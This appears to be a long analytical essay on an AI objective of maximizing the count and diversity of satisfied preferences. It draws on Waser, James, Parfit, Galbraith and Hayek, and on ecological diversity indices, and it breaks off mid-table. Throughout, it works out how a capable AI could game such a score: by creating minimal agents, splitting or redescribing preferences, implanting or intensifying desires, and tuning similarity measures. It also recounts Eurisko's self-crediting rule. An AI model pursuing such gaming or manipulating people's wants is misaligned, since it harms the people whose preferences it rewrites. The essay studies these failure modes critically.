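# What happens when an AI maximizes the count and diversity of satisfied preferences

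## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A preference-satisfaction objective is a rule for an artificial intelligence (AI) that ranks possible worlds by how many wants are fulfilled in them. Some versions also reward variety, so that of two worlds with equally many fulfilled wants, the one whose wants differ more from each other ranks higher. The subject belongs to both AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and moral philosophy, where the theory that good consists in getting what one wants long predates computers. Most of the problems arise in extreme cases. An assistant that ran a few errands under such a rule would probably behave well, but a machine able to create new beings, or to change what existing ones want, might produce a world under the same rule that hardly anyone alive today would choose.

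### Waser's three goals

In a short 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong, AI researcher Mark Waser proposed a rule that covers both the number and the diversity of fulfilled goals. He modelled the post, *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first goal is not to be selfish, and the second is not to be short-sighted or "over-optimize". The third is to "maximize the progress towards and fulfillment of all conscious and willed goals", and to do so "both in terms of numbers and diversity equally", giving the same weight to one's own goals and those of others.

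"Conscious and willed" presumably excludes the set point of a thermostat. "Progress towards" gives partial credit for a goal that is only partly fulfilled. Waser did not define "diversity", and "equally" could mean that the two terms have the same weight in a sum, that they are multiplied together, or only that neither may crowd out the other.

His case for the rule started from coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should do what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Waser contended that this wish would converge on enlightened self-interest. He reasoned that people help those who behave well and withhold help from those who don't, so each person can best get what they want by being ethical and improving the community. Waser concluded that putting these three goals into the kind of goal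 architecture Yudkowsky had described would produce a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a machine that is reliably good for humanity. He added that evolution and history show cooperation to be a stable attractor, a state that societies tend to fall into and stay in.

These arguments address whether an intelligent agent would come to accept the rule, not what it would do after accepting it. They also work only if the agent depends on others. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), Waser reported the objection that an AI might be too powerful for humans to threaten. He replied that many diverse entities outperform a single immense one, so sociability must eventually win, but he granted that a badly designed mind could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem.

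Commenters criticized the post. One found it "much too confused to program an AI with" and could read its warning against over-optimizing only as advice to leave improvable things unimproved. Waser answered that, in his experience, simulations stay within normal ranges until some small omission sends every parameter to an extreme. He also gave the example of a man who sacrifices his happiness for money. The reply was that this man is optimizing the wrong thing, and that an AI that took the advice literally would waste some of its money to make sure it didn't have too much. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with a single top-level goal can drop the disclaimers about subgoals and pursue that goal. Waser accepted this as clear and helpful.

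With that concession, the second goal is no longer an independent constraint, and the third operates alone. Nobody in the thread asked what a machine would do with the third goal. The remark about simulations is arguably the best point anyone made there, and it counts against Waser's own third goal, which a machine could pursue to an extreme through a detail nobody thought to rule out.

Waser kept both ideas in his papers. In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010), he proposed an unchanging top-level goal that would be "optimal for all (including the machines themselves)". By 2014 he was sketching a moral utility function that would score an action by its effect on other individuals' pursuit of goals such as survival, self-improvement, community and reproduction. He still hoped to quantify diversity but had not done so. Waser also endorsed the view that "maximizing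 the number of diverse others" may be the only way to assure humanity's survival. Here the target is the number of diverse beings rather than their goals, so creating new agents looks more like an intended result than a loophole.

It also shows diversity as a means to survival. Yudkowsky had criticized a similar move in his essay *Fake Utility Functions*, using the example of someone who wants a superintelligence to maximize complexity and defends this by saying that complexity increases parental love. Such a person actually values the love, and hasn't searched for what would produce the most complexity. If variety matters because it keeps humanity alive, an AI that maximized variety for its own sake would be pursuing a proxy for survival.

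### James and the satisfaction of demand

The counting half of Waser's rule has a precursor in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), an address by the American philosopher William James to the Philosophical Club of Yale University. James argued that nothing is good or bad in a universe without sentient life. If the universe contains one sentient being, whatever that being feels to be good is good. If a second being joins it and ignores the first, the world has "twice as much of the ethical quality in it", though James complained that such a world lacks ethical unity.

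James thought obligation arises in the same way. "Take any demand, however slight, which any creature, however weak, may make", he wrote, and asked why it should not be met for its own sake. The only reason not to meet it would be a conflicting demand from another creature. He thought the best single measure of goodness usually proposed was the capacity to bring happiness, but people demand countless things without aiming at happiness. He concluded that the most universal principle was that "the essence of good is simply to satisfy demand".

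James thought that the best imaginable world would meet every demand at once, but that in the actual world some ideals have to give way, since a man can't both drink and keep his nerves in condition. His guiding principle was therefore "to satisfy at all times as many demands as we can". This is very nearly Waser's "numbers", except that James held that a desire binds "to the extent of its amount", so a large demand outweighs a small one, whereas a bare count treats them alike.

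James anticipates the diversity half less fully. He wanted the more inclusive side to win, the one that does some justice even to the ideals of the defeated, and told the philosopher always to vote for "the richer universe". But the richness comes from leaving out as few people's ideals as possible. He proposed no separate credit for difference, so if everybody wanted the same thing and got it, the principle of satisfying as many demands as possible would be fully met. Boone (2013), in *Taking God Seriously, but Not Too Seriously*, reads the aim as the largest set of ideals that people can realize together, and describes it as the set that the greatest number "either do, or could, desire to see satisfied". The word "could" extends this to things that somebody might bring people to want.

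Boone also notes that most scholars do not think the essay commits James to any conventional utilitarianism, and it would be odd to treat it as a blueprint for a maximizer. James was appalled by the idea of one moralist having the power to decide which goods survive, and wrote, "Better chaos forever than an order based on any closet-philosopher's rule". He trusted experiment instead, in which societies try out arrangements and learn of bad mistakes from the cries of the wounded. This check fails if an agent can alter the people it harms so that they no longer complain.

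### Preferences, objectives and populations

Here, an agent has a preference when it wants something to be the case; "desire", "goal" and James's "demand" mean the same thing. A preference is satisfied when what the agent wants is the case, whether or not the agent feels satisfied. For example, if a sailor wants his daughter to pass an examination and she passes while he is at sea, his preference is satisfied before he hears the news. If she fails but a forged telegram says she passed, he feels satisfied although his preference has not been met. Under this definition, an AI can't raise its score merely by deceiving people or drugging them into contentment, unless contentment is what they wanted.

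Economists often use "preference" to mean a ranking of outcomes. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality can be written as a utility function, which gives every outcome a single number. Similarly, a machine's objective function assigns a number to each world the machine might bring about, and the machine picks the action with the highest expected number. Under Waser's rule, that number depends on two quantities. The count, N, is the number of satisfied preferences in a world. Diversity, D, is the effective number of kinds among them, where a kind is a class of preferences treated as the same. Three equally common and completely dissimilar kinds give a D of 3. If one becomes far more common than the other two, D falls towards 1.

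A population is fixed if the same individuals exist whatever the agent does, and variable if the agent's choices affect who exists. Comparing outcomes in a variable population requires a population axiology, a rule for ranking worlds with different numbers of individuals. The total view ranks worlds by the sum of welfare, here preference satisfaction. Any extra individual with positive welfare improves the world, which leads to the repugnant conclusion that a big enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent ones. The average view ranks worlds by welfare per individual, so an extra individual improves the world only if their welfare is above the existing average. Waser's "numbers" is much closer to the total view, since the wording doesn't call for dividing the count by the number of agents.

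### Why the objective appeals

Part of the attraction is modesty. A designer who writes down the good life for a superintelligent machine imposes one person's ideal on everybody, and a designer who tells the machine to fulfil whatever goals it finds seems to impose nothing. James's philosopher was in the same position, obliged to throw even his dearest ideals in with the rest. The rule is inclusive as well. Waser objected to extrapolating the volition of humankind alone, and wanted no distinction according to the material a mind runs on. Diversity then answers an old worry about maximizers. A universe filled with copies of one contented creature has an enormous N, but its D is 1, so a rule that takes both terms seriously would seem to exclude it. (A separate tradition in ethics values variety for its own sake.)

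All this assumes that an AI aligned with one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that an AI aligned with many people should maximize the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this assumption preferentist. They would rather align each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. The assumption is common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, 87% used some form of utility maximization and 79% did not define values. The sample is skewed toward these approaches because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works on training models with human feedback, but those works have shaped much of the field.

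Critics doubt that preferences are the right thing to maximize. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a preference ordering mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. It also leaves out people's reasons, so someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether they are driven by ambition or by other people's expectations. Filtering out the bad preferences requires a standard from outside the preferences themselves, which weakens the claim to impose no ideal. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated human preferences as a target altogether, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction.

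These objections are mostly about the quality of the preferences people already have. A maximizer raises a different problem, which would remain even if nothing were wrong with those preferences.

### From helping people to changing them

Suppose a village has 100 people with ten preferences each, and 600 of those 1,000 preferences are satisfied. An AI that can change neither the villagers nor their wants can raise N only by satisfying some of the other 400. It mends roofs, cures illnesses and looks for compromises where wants conflict. Counting diversity also has a sensible effect, because the AI gives one villager's wish for a working harpsichord some priority over a fortieth request for a bread oven. Even here the objective has flaws, such as giving a wish to stay alive no more weight than a wish for a warmer porch, but the AI broadly helps the villagers.

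If the AI can build new agents, the one that takes the fewest resources is a minimal agent, an artificial being with a single preference, such as that a particular lamp be lit. Under Waser's wording, it would have to be conscious to count. Nobody knows what that would take, but this example assumes the AI can do it. A million of these agents with their lamps lit would add 1,000,000 to N, while satisfying every preference in the village would add 400. If the lamps and the villagers needed the same electricity, an AI maximizing N would give it to the lamps.

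The AI could also raise N by changing what people want. It could persuade them to give up the 400 frustrated wishes and adopt easier ones, so that the woman who wanted to climb a mountain now wants to stay where she is. N would rise from 600 to 1,000 without anyone being helped. A crude form of this power already exists. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) gather evidence that preferences shift with framing, with the tools people use and with the choices they have just made. They argue that AI systems therefore help form the wants they are supposed to serve. They see the task as governing that influence, and a rule that only counts satisfied wants does not do this.

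The same example shows the difference between two goals that James equated, satisfying as many demands as possible and "awakening the least sum of dissatisfactions". If we ignore the strength of demands, the two goals are equivalent while the number of demands stays fixed. Satisfied and frustrated preferences always add up to 1,000 in the village, so raising one number lowers the other. The goals differ once the total can change. A million lit lamps greatly increase the number of satisfied preferences without removing any frustration, while a village with nobody left in it has neither frustrated nor satisfied preferences.

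Waser cites an early case of a real program that found such a route. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote to discover useful rules of thumb, scored each rule for its worth. One rule soon reached 999, nearly the highest score possible, and Lenat could not at first see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a valuable new conjecture.

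Under a literal version of Waser's objective, a capable AI has four such incentives. It gains by creating agents, because each new one can bring satisfied preferences with it. It also gains by multiplying the preferences of existing agents, for instance by giving each villager a hundred small wishes that will come true anyway. Because resources are limited, it does best to favour preferences that need few resources to satisfy, both when choosing whom to help and when deciding what new agents should want. And because a million agents who all want the same lamp would pull D down towards 1, it has a reason to add variety, perhaps by making each agent want a different shade of blue. Preferences that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, such as the exact shade, would be trivial variants, and whether they raise the score depends on the measure of diversity, which Waser left open.

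## Counting preferences, and how the count can be inflated

Before a machine can maximize the number of satisfied preferences, somebody has to decide what counts as one preference. Preferences are hard to count because they don't have clear boundaries. Waser left diversity undefined, and he may have thought that number needed no definition.

### One dinner, many preferences

Suppose a villager wants a good dinner. One observer records a single preference, while another records twenty, including that the soup be hot, that the bread be fresh, and that nobody quarrel. If the dinner goes well, N rises by 1 on the first list and by 20 on the second, although the villager and the dinner are the same. Counting combinations lengthens the list further. Someone who wants hot soup and fresh bread presumably also wants to have both, which turns two preferences into three. If every combination counts,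 n preferences become 2ⁿ − 1, so the second observer's twenty become 1,048,575.

The economist's sense of "preference" causes a similar problem. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes a desire as a relation between an agent and one object. A preference relates an agent to two things, one preferred to the other. If every such comparison counts as a preference, a person who ranks m outcomes without ties has m(m − 1)/2 preferences, one for each pair. That makes 45 preferences for 10 outcomes and 4,950 for 100.

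Not all of these can be satisfied at once. A comparison between two dinners that nobody serves isn't obviously satisfied or frustrated, so it seems natural to count only the comparisons that involve the dinner actually served. If the villager gets her favourite of ten dinners, it beats nine others and N rises by 9. If the list distinguishes ten versions of each dinner, differing by a pinch of salt, her favourite of the 100 beats 99 others. Even the fiftieth-best beats 50, so a mediocre dinner on a long list scores higher than the best dinner on a short one. The mediocre dinner also frustrates 49 comparisons, but those don't lower N.

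An AI that chooses the description can therefore raise N without changing anything else. Its designers could try to fix the description in advance, but they can't infer the right one from people's behaviour alone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for research on how preferences form and shift, cites Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that an observer who makes no normative assumptions cannot learn both what an agent prefers and how rational the agent is. A man who takes the same chair every evening might want that chair, or might just have a habit. Many lists of wants fit the same behaviour, and an AI that writes the list has a reason to favour a long one.

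Even one person's preferences can be counted in different ways. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, compares a decision to an election among the parts of a brain. If 55 votes out of 100 favour staying up to answer a comment and 45 favour going to sleep, an observer could record one weak preference for staying up or 100 opposed preferences. Tomasik thinks this rarely matters, since the net result is 10 votes for staying up either way. He is right about a score that subtracts the losing votes, but N counts only satisfied preferences, so staying up would add one to N under the first description and 55 under the second.

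### Counting only basic preferences

One fix is to count only what people want for its own sake. The blog post *theorizing about desire* (2008) gives the example of a prisoner who wants a hacksaw in order to escape. He loses nothing if he escapes without the hacksaw, and it is no use to him if he stays in his cell, so counting both wishes would be double-counting. Under this rule, the villager's wishes for a lit stove and a borrowed pan aren't counted, because she has them only for the sake of dinner.

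The rule excludes preferences for means, but not preferences for parts of something larger. A prisoner may want a hacksaw only as a means to freedom, but hot soup is part of a good dinner, and someone who wants the dinner may well want the soup for itself. A designer could count only preferences described in the most general terms, but then each person might have only one, that life go as they would like, and we would learn very little from the count about how anyone was doing. The rule also doesn't stop an AI from turning means into ends. For example, the AI could make the escaped prisoner love hacksaws for their own sake and then supply many of them.

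### Weighting by strength

Greaves and Lederman reject the bare count for a different reason. Someone who wants a good job much more than a bicycle is better off getting only the job than only the bicycle. A count treats the two outcomes as equally good because each satisfies one desire. Using the percentage of satisfied desires has the same defect.

The usual response is to weight each desire by its strength. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, writes a person's welfare at a given time as

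W = Σ D(x) · S(x)

where D(x) is how strongly the person desires x, S(x) is the degree to which x is the case, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over everything the person desires. This is the totalist version of the desire theory. Here splitting gains nothing, provided that the parts share the strength of the whole. If the wish for a good dinner has strength 10, its twenty parts must have strengths that add up to 10. An AI free to give each part the full 10 would still get 200.

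Measuring the strength of preferences is harder. The standard method infers it from choices between gambles. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B lies 70% of the way up from C to A. The method fixes neither the zero nor the unit, so the scores for C, B and A could be 0, 0.7 and 1, or 0, 700 and 1,000. This is harmless when comparing options for one person. But when an AI adds up several people's scores, the person whose scores span the widest range dominates the total, and nothing in people's separate rankings determines how wide each range should be.

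Greaves and Lederman examine a well-known attempt to set the units by asking people to compare being one person with one set of tastes to being another person with another set. They conclude that this is not an attractive solution. Barrett (2021), in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, is more hopeful and argues that theorists should build on desires rather than comparative preferences and add them up as totalism does.

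If Barrett is right and an AI can measure the strength of preferences on a common scale, it has a reason to make people want things more. Suppose a villager has a dry roof and wants it to stay dry with a strength of 2. Raising that strength to 200 adds 198 to the total strength of satisfied preferences without improving the roof. Tomasik imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them, twice as strongly. Tomasik concludes that it is best to leave the towers unbuilt. An AI maximizing total strength would also leave them unbuilt, and would then make Dorothy hate them a thousand times more. A cap on strength would limit this, but the AI would still gain by raising every satisfied preference to the cap.

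### A fixed total for each agent

Another repair gives every agent the same total weight, say 1, and divides it among the agent's preferences in proportion to their strength. An agent's score is the share of its weight that falls on satisfied preferences. Hemmerich discusses such a rule, proportionalism, as a theory of one person's welfare. Multiplying the strength of every preference an agent has by 1,000 leaves its score unchanged, which solves the problem of units.

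To compare the rules, take a villager with ten equally strong wishes, six of them satisfied. The table shows the total score after each of four changes, made separately. None of the changes satisfies any of the four frustrated wishes.

| Change | Bare count | Sum weighted by strength | Fixed total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Describe one satisfied wish as twenty | 25 | 6 | 0.60 |
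| Make the six satisfied wishes ten times stronger | 6 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Add 90 wishes that are already satisfied | 96 | 96 | 0.96 |
| Create one minimal agent with its lamp lit | 7 | 7 | 1.60 |

A fixed total stops the AI from gaining by redescribing preferences. The AI can still gain by strengthening or adding wishes, but only until a person's score reaches 1. It can add at most another 0.4 to this villager's score, honestly or dishonestly, whereas each new minimal agent adds a full 1. The AI now has an incentive to make more agents rather than more preferences, and the number of agents has no such limit.

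The share of preferences satisfied also ignores how many preferences a person has. Hemmerich describes Anna, who is so depressed that she has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day. She does lie in bed all day, so proportionalism gives her a perfect score. The rule also requires defining an agent, which may be no easier than defining a preference. Tomasik has a defender of hedonism reply that people "are not unified entities" but contain several selves. If an AI could choose how many selves to recognize, it could again raise its score by redescribing people.

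### Giving people new preferences

Unlike the twenty parts of a dinner, the 90 extra wishes in the table are desires the villager really has. Hemmerich calls a desire trivially satisfied if its object is already the case when the person forms it. Gertrude, for example, turns 80 and forms the desire to live past 70, then the desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. She has no other reason for wanting these things and, by stipulation, feels no gratitude or pleasure about them. Under totalism, each new desire makes her better off. Each also makes her better off if the theory subtracts frustrated desires from satisfied ones, or under proportionalism unless her score is already perfect.

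Hemmerich finds this absurd and looks for a restriction that would prevent it. Counting only desires that would survive full information doesn't help, since Gertrude knows all the facts, and neither does counting only desires about one's own life. Excluding desires that are already satisfied would mean that a woman who forms the desire to live past 50 one second before her birthday benefits, while a woman who forms it on the stroke of midnight does not. Excluding desires for anything almost certain to happen is too strict, because it implies that a favourite lunch does no good to someone who was sure to get it.

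The result about Gertrude matters if a machine can put desires into people's heads. Wishes that are already satisfied are ideal for such a machine, because satisfying them requires no work beyond the editing. A defender of totalism might call the result a harmless oddity, since real people form few such desires and can't produce them at will. That is a fair defense of a theory about human welfare, but it doesn't apply to a machine that can produce these desires.

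The British philosopher Derek Parfit had described a less trivial case in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asks the reader to imagine being injected with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You feel nothing from the doses themselves, and you will never run out. You would rather not become an addict and will always regret it, but only mildly, since the main inconvenience is having to carry the drug around.

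Suppose we add up preferences by strength, and each morning's craving has a strength of 50 while the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 20. Even if we subtract the regret again every day, each morning brings a net gain of 30, and 10,000 mornings bring 300,000. The injection therefore counts as a large benefit, although you didn't want it and it gave you nothing you enjoy. Waser's N would not subtract the regret at all.

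Parfit shows that we can't fix the count by ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain intensely wants it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire, because without it the state would not be painful. If unwanted desires didn't count, great pain could not be bad for anyone.

Other philosophers have tried to defend the simple theory. Chris Heathwood, for example, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to get it. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, the distinction is meant to deal with compulsive desires, and Parfit's addict may have only a compulsion. This might resolve Parfit's example as he describes it, but an AI could design a drug whose doses the addict found genuinely attractive. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood argues that artificially aroused desires are either not defective or defective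 in a way the theory can accommodate.

Yu, in *Hidden Desires* (2022), suggests a strategy that could also apply here, which is to point out that descriptions of such cases tend to leave out desires real people have, including the desire not to have their psychology changed artificially. Forcing the injection on someone would frustrate that desire and lower the sum. But the size of the reduction depends on the desire's strength, and a long enough series of cravings would outweigh any finite reduction. The AI could also remove the desire along with the rest.

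### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit responds by changing which preferences count. He calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's desires, with fulfilled ones as positive numbers and unfulfilled ones as negative. A global theory counts only preferences about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. On a global theory, the addiction is bad for you because, both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without it. The morning cravings do not count separately, since you already considered them when you formed that preference.

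Parfit gives another reason to prefer the global version. Suppose you could have either fifty superb years or an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living. If a superb year is worth 1,000 units and a drab one 1, the drab life has the larger sum after 50,000 years. This is the repugnant conclusion within a single life. Parfit does not believe the drab life would be better, and he thinks people would probably globally prefer the fifty years whichever life they had.

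The global reply handles redescription well. It no longer matters whether the dinner involves one wish or twenty, because the theory considers only how the person ranks lives containing such dinners. Hemmerich objects that Gertrude's desire to live past 70 is itself about her whole life, so global desires can be trivially satisfied too. This objection works against a theory that adds up a list of global desires, but it seems weaker against one that uses a single ranking of complete lives, because there is nothing to add up within a life.

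The reply is much weaker against an AI that can edit the ranking itself. If the injection also makes you think that a life built around the morning dose is the best life, you will globally prefer to be an addict, although you globally preferred not to be one before. Parfit's verdict relied on your global preferences before and after the injection agreeing.

Parfit considers a mild version of such a conflict. If he stays at home to read *King Lear*, he will be glad he stayed, and if he goes to a party, he will be glad he went. If we judged only by the preference he ends up with, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit therefore compares how strong his preference would be in each case. If he would be very glad about the play and only mildly glad about the party, the play gives him the better evening. This comparison is sensible when nobody has manipulated how glad he would be. But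 an AI could make the edited preference as strong as necessary, so the incentive to intensify wants would return at the level of whole lives.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that the global desire theory is indistinguishable from the theory that well-being is satisfaction with one's life overall, and that these are the only theories on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well. If so, an AI could succeed by making everyone content with life as it is. People would still judge their own lives, but the AI would have changed how they judge them.

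The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones in return for greater lifetime satisfaction. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would rather honour their existing attachments. An objective would reflect this only if it gave the person's preferences before the pill some authority over the ones the pill produces, and no improvement in how preferences are counted would do that.

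### Wants created by the process that satisfies them

Economists argued about a version of this problem around 1960, in a dispute over consumer demand. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding him the goods makes sense if the demons come uninvited, but if he has cultivated them himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stir them up further, he might wonder whether the answer is "more goods or fewer demons".

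Galbraith thought rich societies were in the second position. Producers make goods and use advertising to make people want them. American firms spent about $110 billion on advertising in 1987, according to a later edition of the book. Rising consumption creates wants too, because people come to want what their neighbours have. Galbraith argued that nobody can defend production on the ground that it satisfies wants if production created those wants. He did not object to satisfying frivolous or even immoral wants. Higher output might then bring no more welfare, since there would be more wants as well as more satisfaction, but N would be higher.

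The economist Friedrich Hayek called this a non sequitur. In *The Non Sequitur of the “Dependence Effect”* (1961), he accepted that hardly any wants are innate beyond food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from those around them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with" himself. It would still be absurd to conclude that literature has little value. Schools try to give children a taste for poetry, and few people think the taste is worthless because a teacher caused it.

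Hayek seems right that a want can have a social cause and still matter. A rule that excluded every want with an outside cause would exclude nearly everything people care about. Under that rule, an AI would also get no credit for teaching a child to read and then providing the books.

But the second part of Hayek's reply depends on how markets work. He denied that any producer can determine what consumers want, because each is only one influence among many, competing with rivals and with the example of other consumers, which is a stronger influence than any single advertiser. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". An AI able to edit preferences would be such a producer, and if it were powerful enough, it would have no rivals. Under N, a love of Austen that a reader picked up from friends would still count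 the same as a craving that the AI installed because it already had the means to satisfy it.

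## What a diversity index measures

Diversity is the part of Waser's rule that might restrain such an AI. The formula for diversity, D, determines how much the AI loses by installing the same craving in a million people. Since the mid-twentieth century, ecologists have proposed dozens of diversity formulas for communities of birds or beetles. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) points out that the mathematics applies to any collection of objects sorted into types, so it can apply to preferences too.

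### Shares and the order q

Suppose a village has 1,000 satisfied preferences, of which 900 are for bread, 50 for music and 50 for a garden, and assume for now that these three kinds have nothing in common. A simple count gives three kinds of satisfied preference, but in another sense the village has little more than one, because a preference picked at random will probably be for bread.

The Hill numbers, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, cover both views with a single formula. If pᵢ is the share of kind i, the diversity of order q is

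D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the sum runs over the kinds that are present and q is a number from 0 upwards.

At q = 0, every kind contributes 1 to the sum, so D is the number of kinds, here 3, which ecologists call richness. At q = 2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815, which is the probability that two preferences picked at random are of the same kind. D is 1/0.815, or about 1.23, and ecologists call this the inverse Simpson index. At q = 1, the exponent is undefined, but as q approaches 1, D approaches exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of Shannon entropy. For the village this is about 1.48. As q goes to infinity, D approaches 1 divided by the largest share, or about 1.11.

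The choice of q determines how much rare kinds matter. If one villager wants a telescope and gets it, and no other satisfied preference is of that kind, D rises by 1 at q = 0, by about 0.011 at q = 1 and by about 0.0025 at q = 2. At q = 0, an AI gains no diversity from satisfying a second preference of the same kind. At higher values, it does better to make the common kinds more equal in number.

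The choice of q can also change which of two worlds counts as more diverse. If half of a village's satisfied preferences are for bread and half are for music, its D is 2 at every q. It is therefore less diverse than the first village at q = 0, but more diverse at q = 1 or q = 2.

Ecologists can avoid settling on one value of q by plotting D against q and comparing whole curves, as Leinster and Cobbold recommend in *Measuring diversity*. The curves often cross, as they did for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites in one survey of seabed animals off Norway. An ecologist can learn something from where two curves cross, but a maximizer needs a single ranking. In their handbook chapter *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained what q represents or why anyone should choose one value over another. They contrast q with risk aversion, which economists can at least relate to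 how quickly extra income loses its value to a person.

### Proportions and numbers

Hill numbers are effective numbers at every q, so n equally abundant kinds that have nothing in common always have a D of n. Hill numbers also have the replication property, which means that if several islands are equally large and diverse and share no kinds, their combined diversity is the diversity of one island times the number of islands. For example, two villages of equal size that share no kinds and each have a D of 3 have a combined D of 6.

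Shannon entropy lacks this property. Going from 8 equally common kinds to 16 raises the entropy only from 2.08 to 2.77. A rule that weighs numbers and diversity "equally" needs a scale on which "twice as diverse" is meaningful, and effective numbers provide one. Leinster proves in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) that the Hill numbers of every order satisfy replication, and he characterizes the Hill number of each positive, finite order by properties that a reasonable measure ought to have. His reasoning starts from the idea that the diversity of a group of islands comes from the variation between islands and the average variation within them.

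D depends only on proportions, which is its most important property for Waser's rule. Leinster and Meckes point out that half a forest may burn down, or a patient may lose 90% of their gut bacteria, without any change in diversity, as long as the mixture stays the same. Three satisfied preferences of three different kinds have a D of 3, and so do three billion divided equally among the same kinds.

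An AI that maximized D alone would therefore have no reason to satisfy more preferences, and would sometimes have a reason to frustrate them. In the village, it could stop 850 of the 900 bread deliveries, leaving 50 satisfied preferences of each kind. D at q = 2 would rise from 1.23 to 3, while N would fall from 1,000 to 150. Under the full rule, the fall in N counts against doing this, and whether it outweighs the rise in D depends on how the rule combines the two.

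### Adding similarity

The usual diversity indices are crude because they treat every kind as wholly different from every other. Leinster and Cobbold complain that six species of barnacle score as high on them as six dramatically different species. In the village, wishes for a wheat loaf and a rye loaf would score the same as wishes for a loaf and a harpsichord.

Their remedy is to assign a similarity Zᵢⱼ, from 0 to 1, to each pair of kinds. For each kind i, they then calculate

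(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

which is the average similarity between kind i and a member of the collection picked at random. They describe this as the ordinariness of the kind. Diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness, and q determines which type of average to use:

D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

If different kinds have nothing in common, (Zp)ᵢ is simply pᵢ and the formula gives the Hill number.

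Suppose a third of the satisfied preferences are for wheat loaves, a third for rye loaves and a third for harpsichords. The two kinds of loaf have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the harpsichords. Each kind of loaf has an ordinariness of (1 + 0.9)/3, or 0.63, and harpsichords have 0.33. The arithmetic mean of these values across the preferences is 0.53, so D at q = 2 is 1.88 rather than 3. Even at q = 0, which gives rare kinds the most weight, D is only 2.05, so the two kinds of loaf count as little more than one.

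This makes D fairly robust to relabelling. Leinster and Cobbold take three kinds with shares of 10%, 30% and 60% and imagine that biologists split the largest in half. If the halves count as wholly different, the diversity of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If they have a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 1.75, and if they are identical, it does not change. An AI could multiply N by describing one dinner as twenty preferences, but splitting one kind into near-identical ones would raise D much less.

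The protection depends on how similarities are assigned. Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no canonical way to assign them, and reply that diversity is subjective because it depends on which characteristics people consider important. They illustrate the effect with counts of six butterfly species from the Ecuadorian rainforest. If all six species are treated as wholly different, D at q = 2 is 3.68 in the canopy and 3.21 in the understorey below. If species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, a value they say they chose arbitrarily, the figures become 2.43 and 2.84. The ranking reverses because 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus.

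This flexibility is useful to an ecologist, since a community can be genetically diverse but functionally uniform. In an AI's objective, the similarities are part of the goal, and an AI that could influence them could raise D without changing any preferences. It could do this even if the distances were fixed, by influencing how they are converted to similarities. A common formula for similarity is Z = e^(−ud), where d is the distance between two kinds and u is a constant. Two shades of blue at a distance of 0.1 have a similarity of 0.90 if u is 1, but 0.007 if u is 50.

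### How much variants can add

A simple case shows how far an AI could raise D by adding variants. Suppose there are n equally common kinds, and every two of them have the same similarity z. Each kind has a similarity of 1 to itself and z to the n − 1 others, all of which have a share of 1/n. Its ordinariness is therefore

(Zp)ᵢ = (1 + (n − 1)z)/n

Because this is the same for every kind, every type of average gives the same result, and q drops out. Diversity is the reciprocal:

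D = n/(1 + (n − 1)z)

With z = 0, this is n. With any larger z, D levels off near 1/z as n grows, as the table shows.

| Similarity of each pair | D with 10 kinds | D with 100 kinds | D with 1,000 kinds | D with 1,000,000 kinds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
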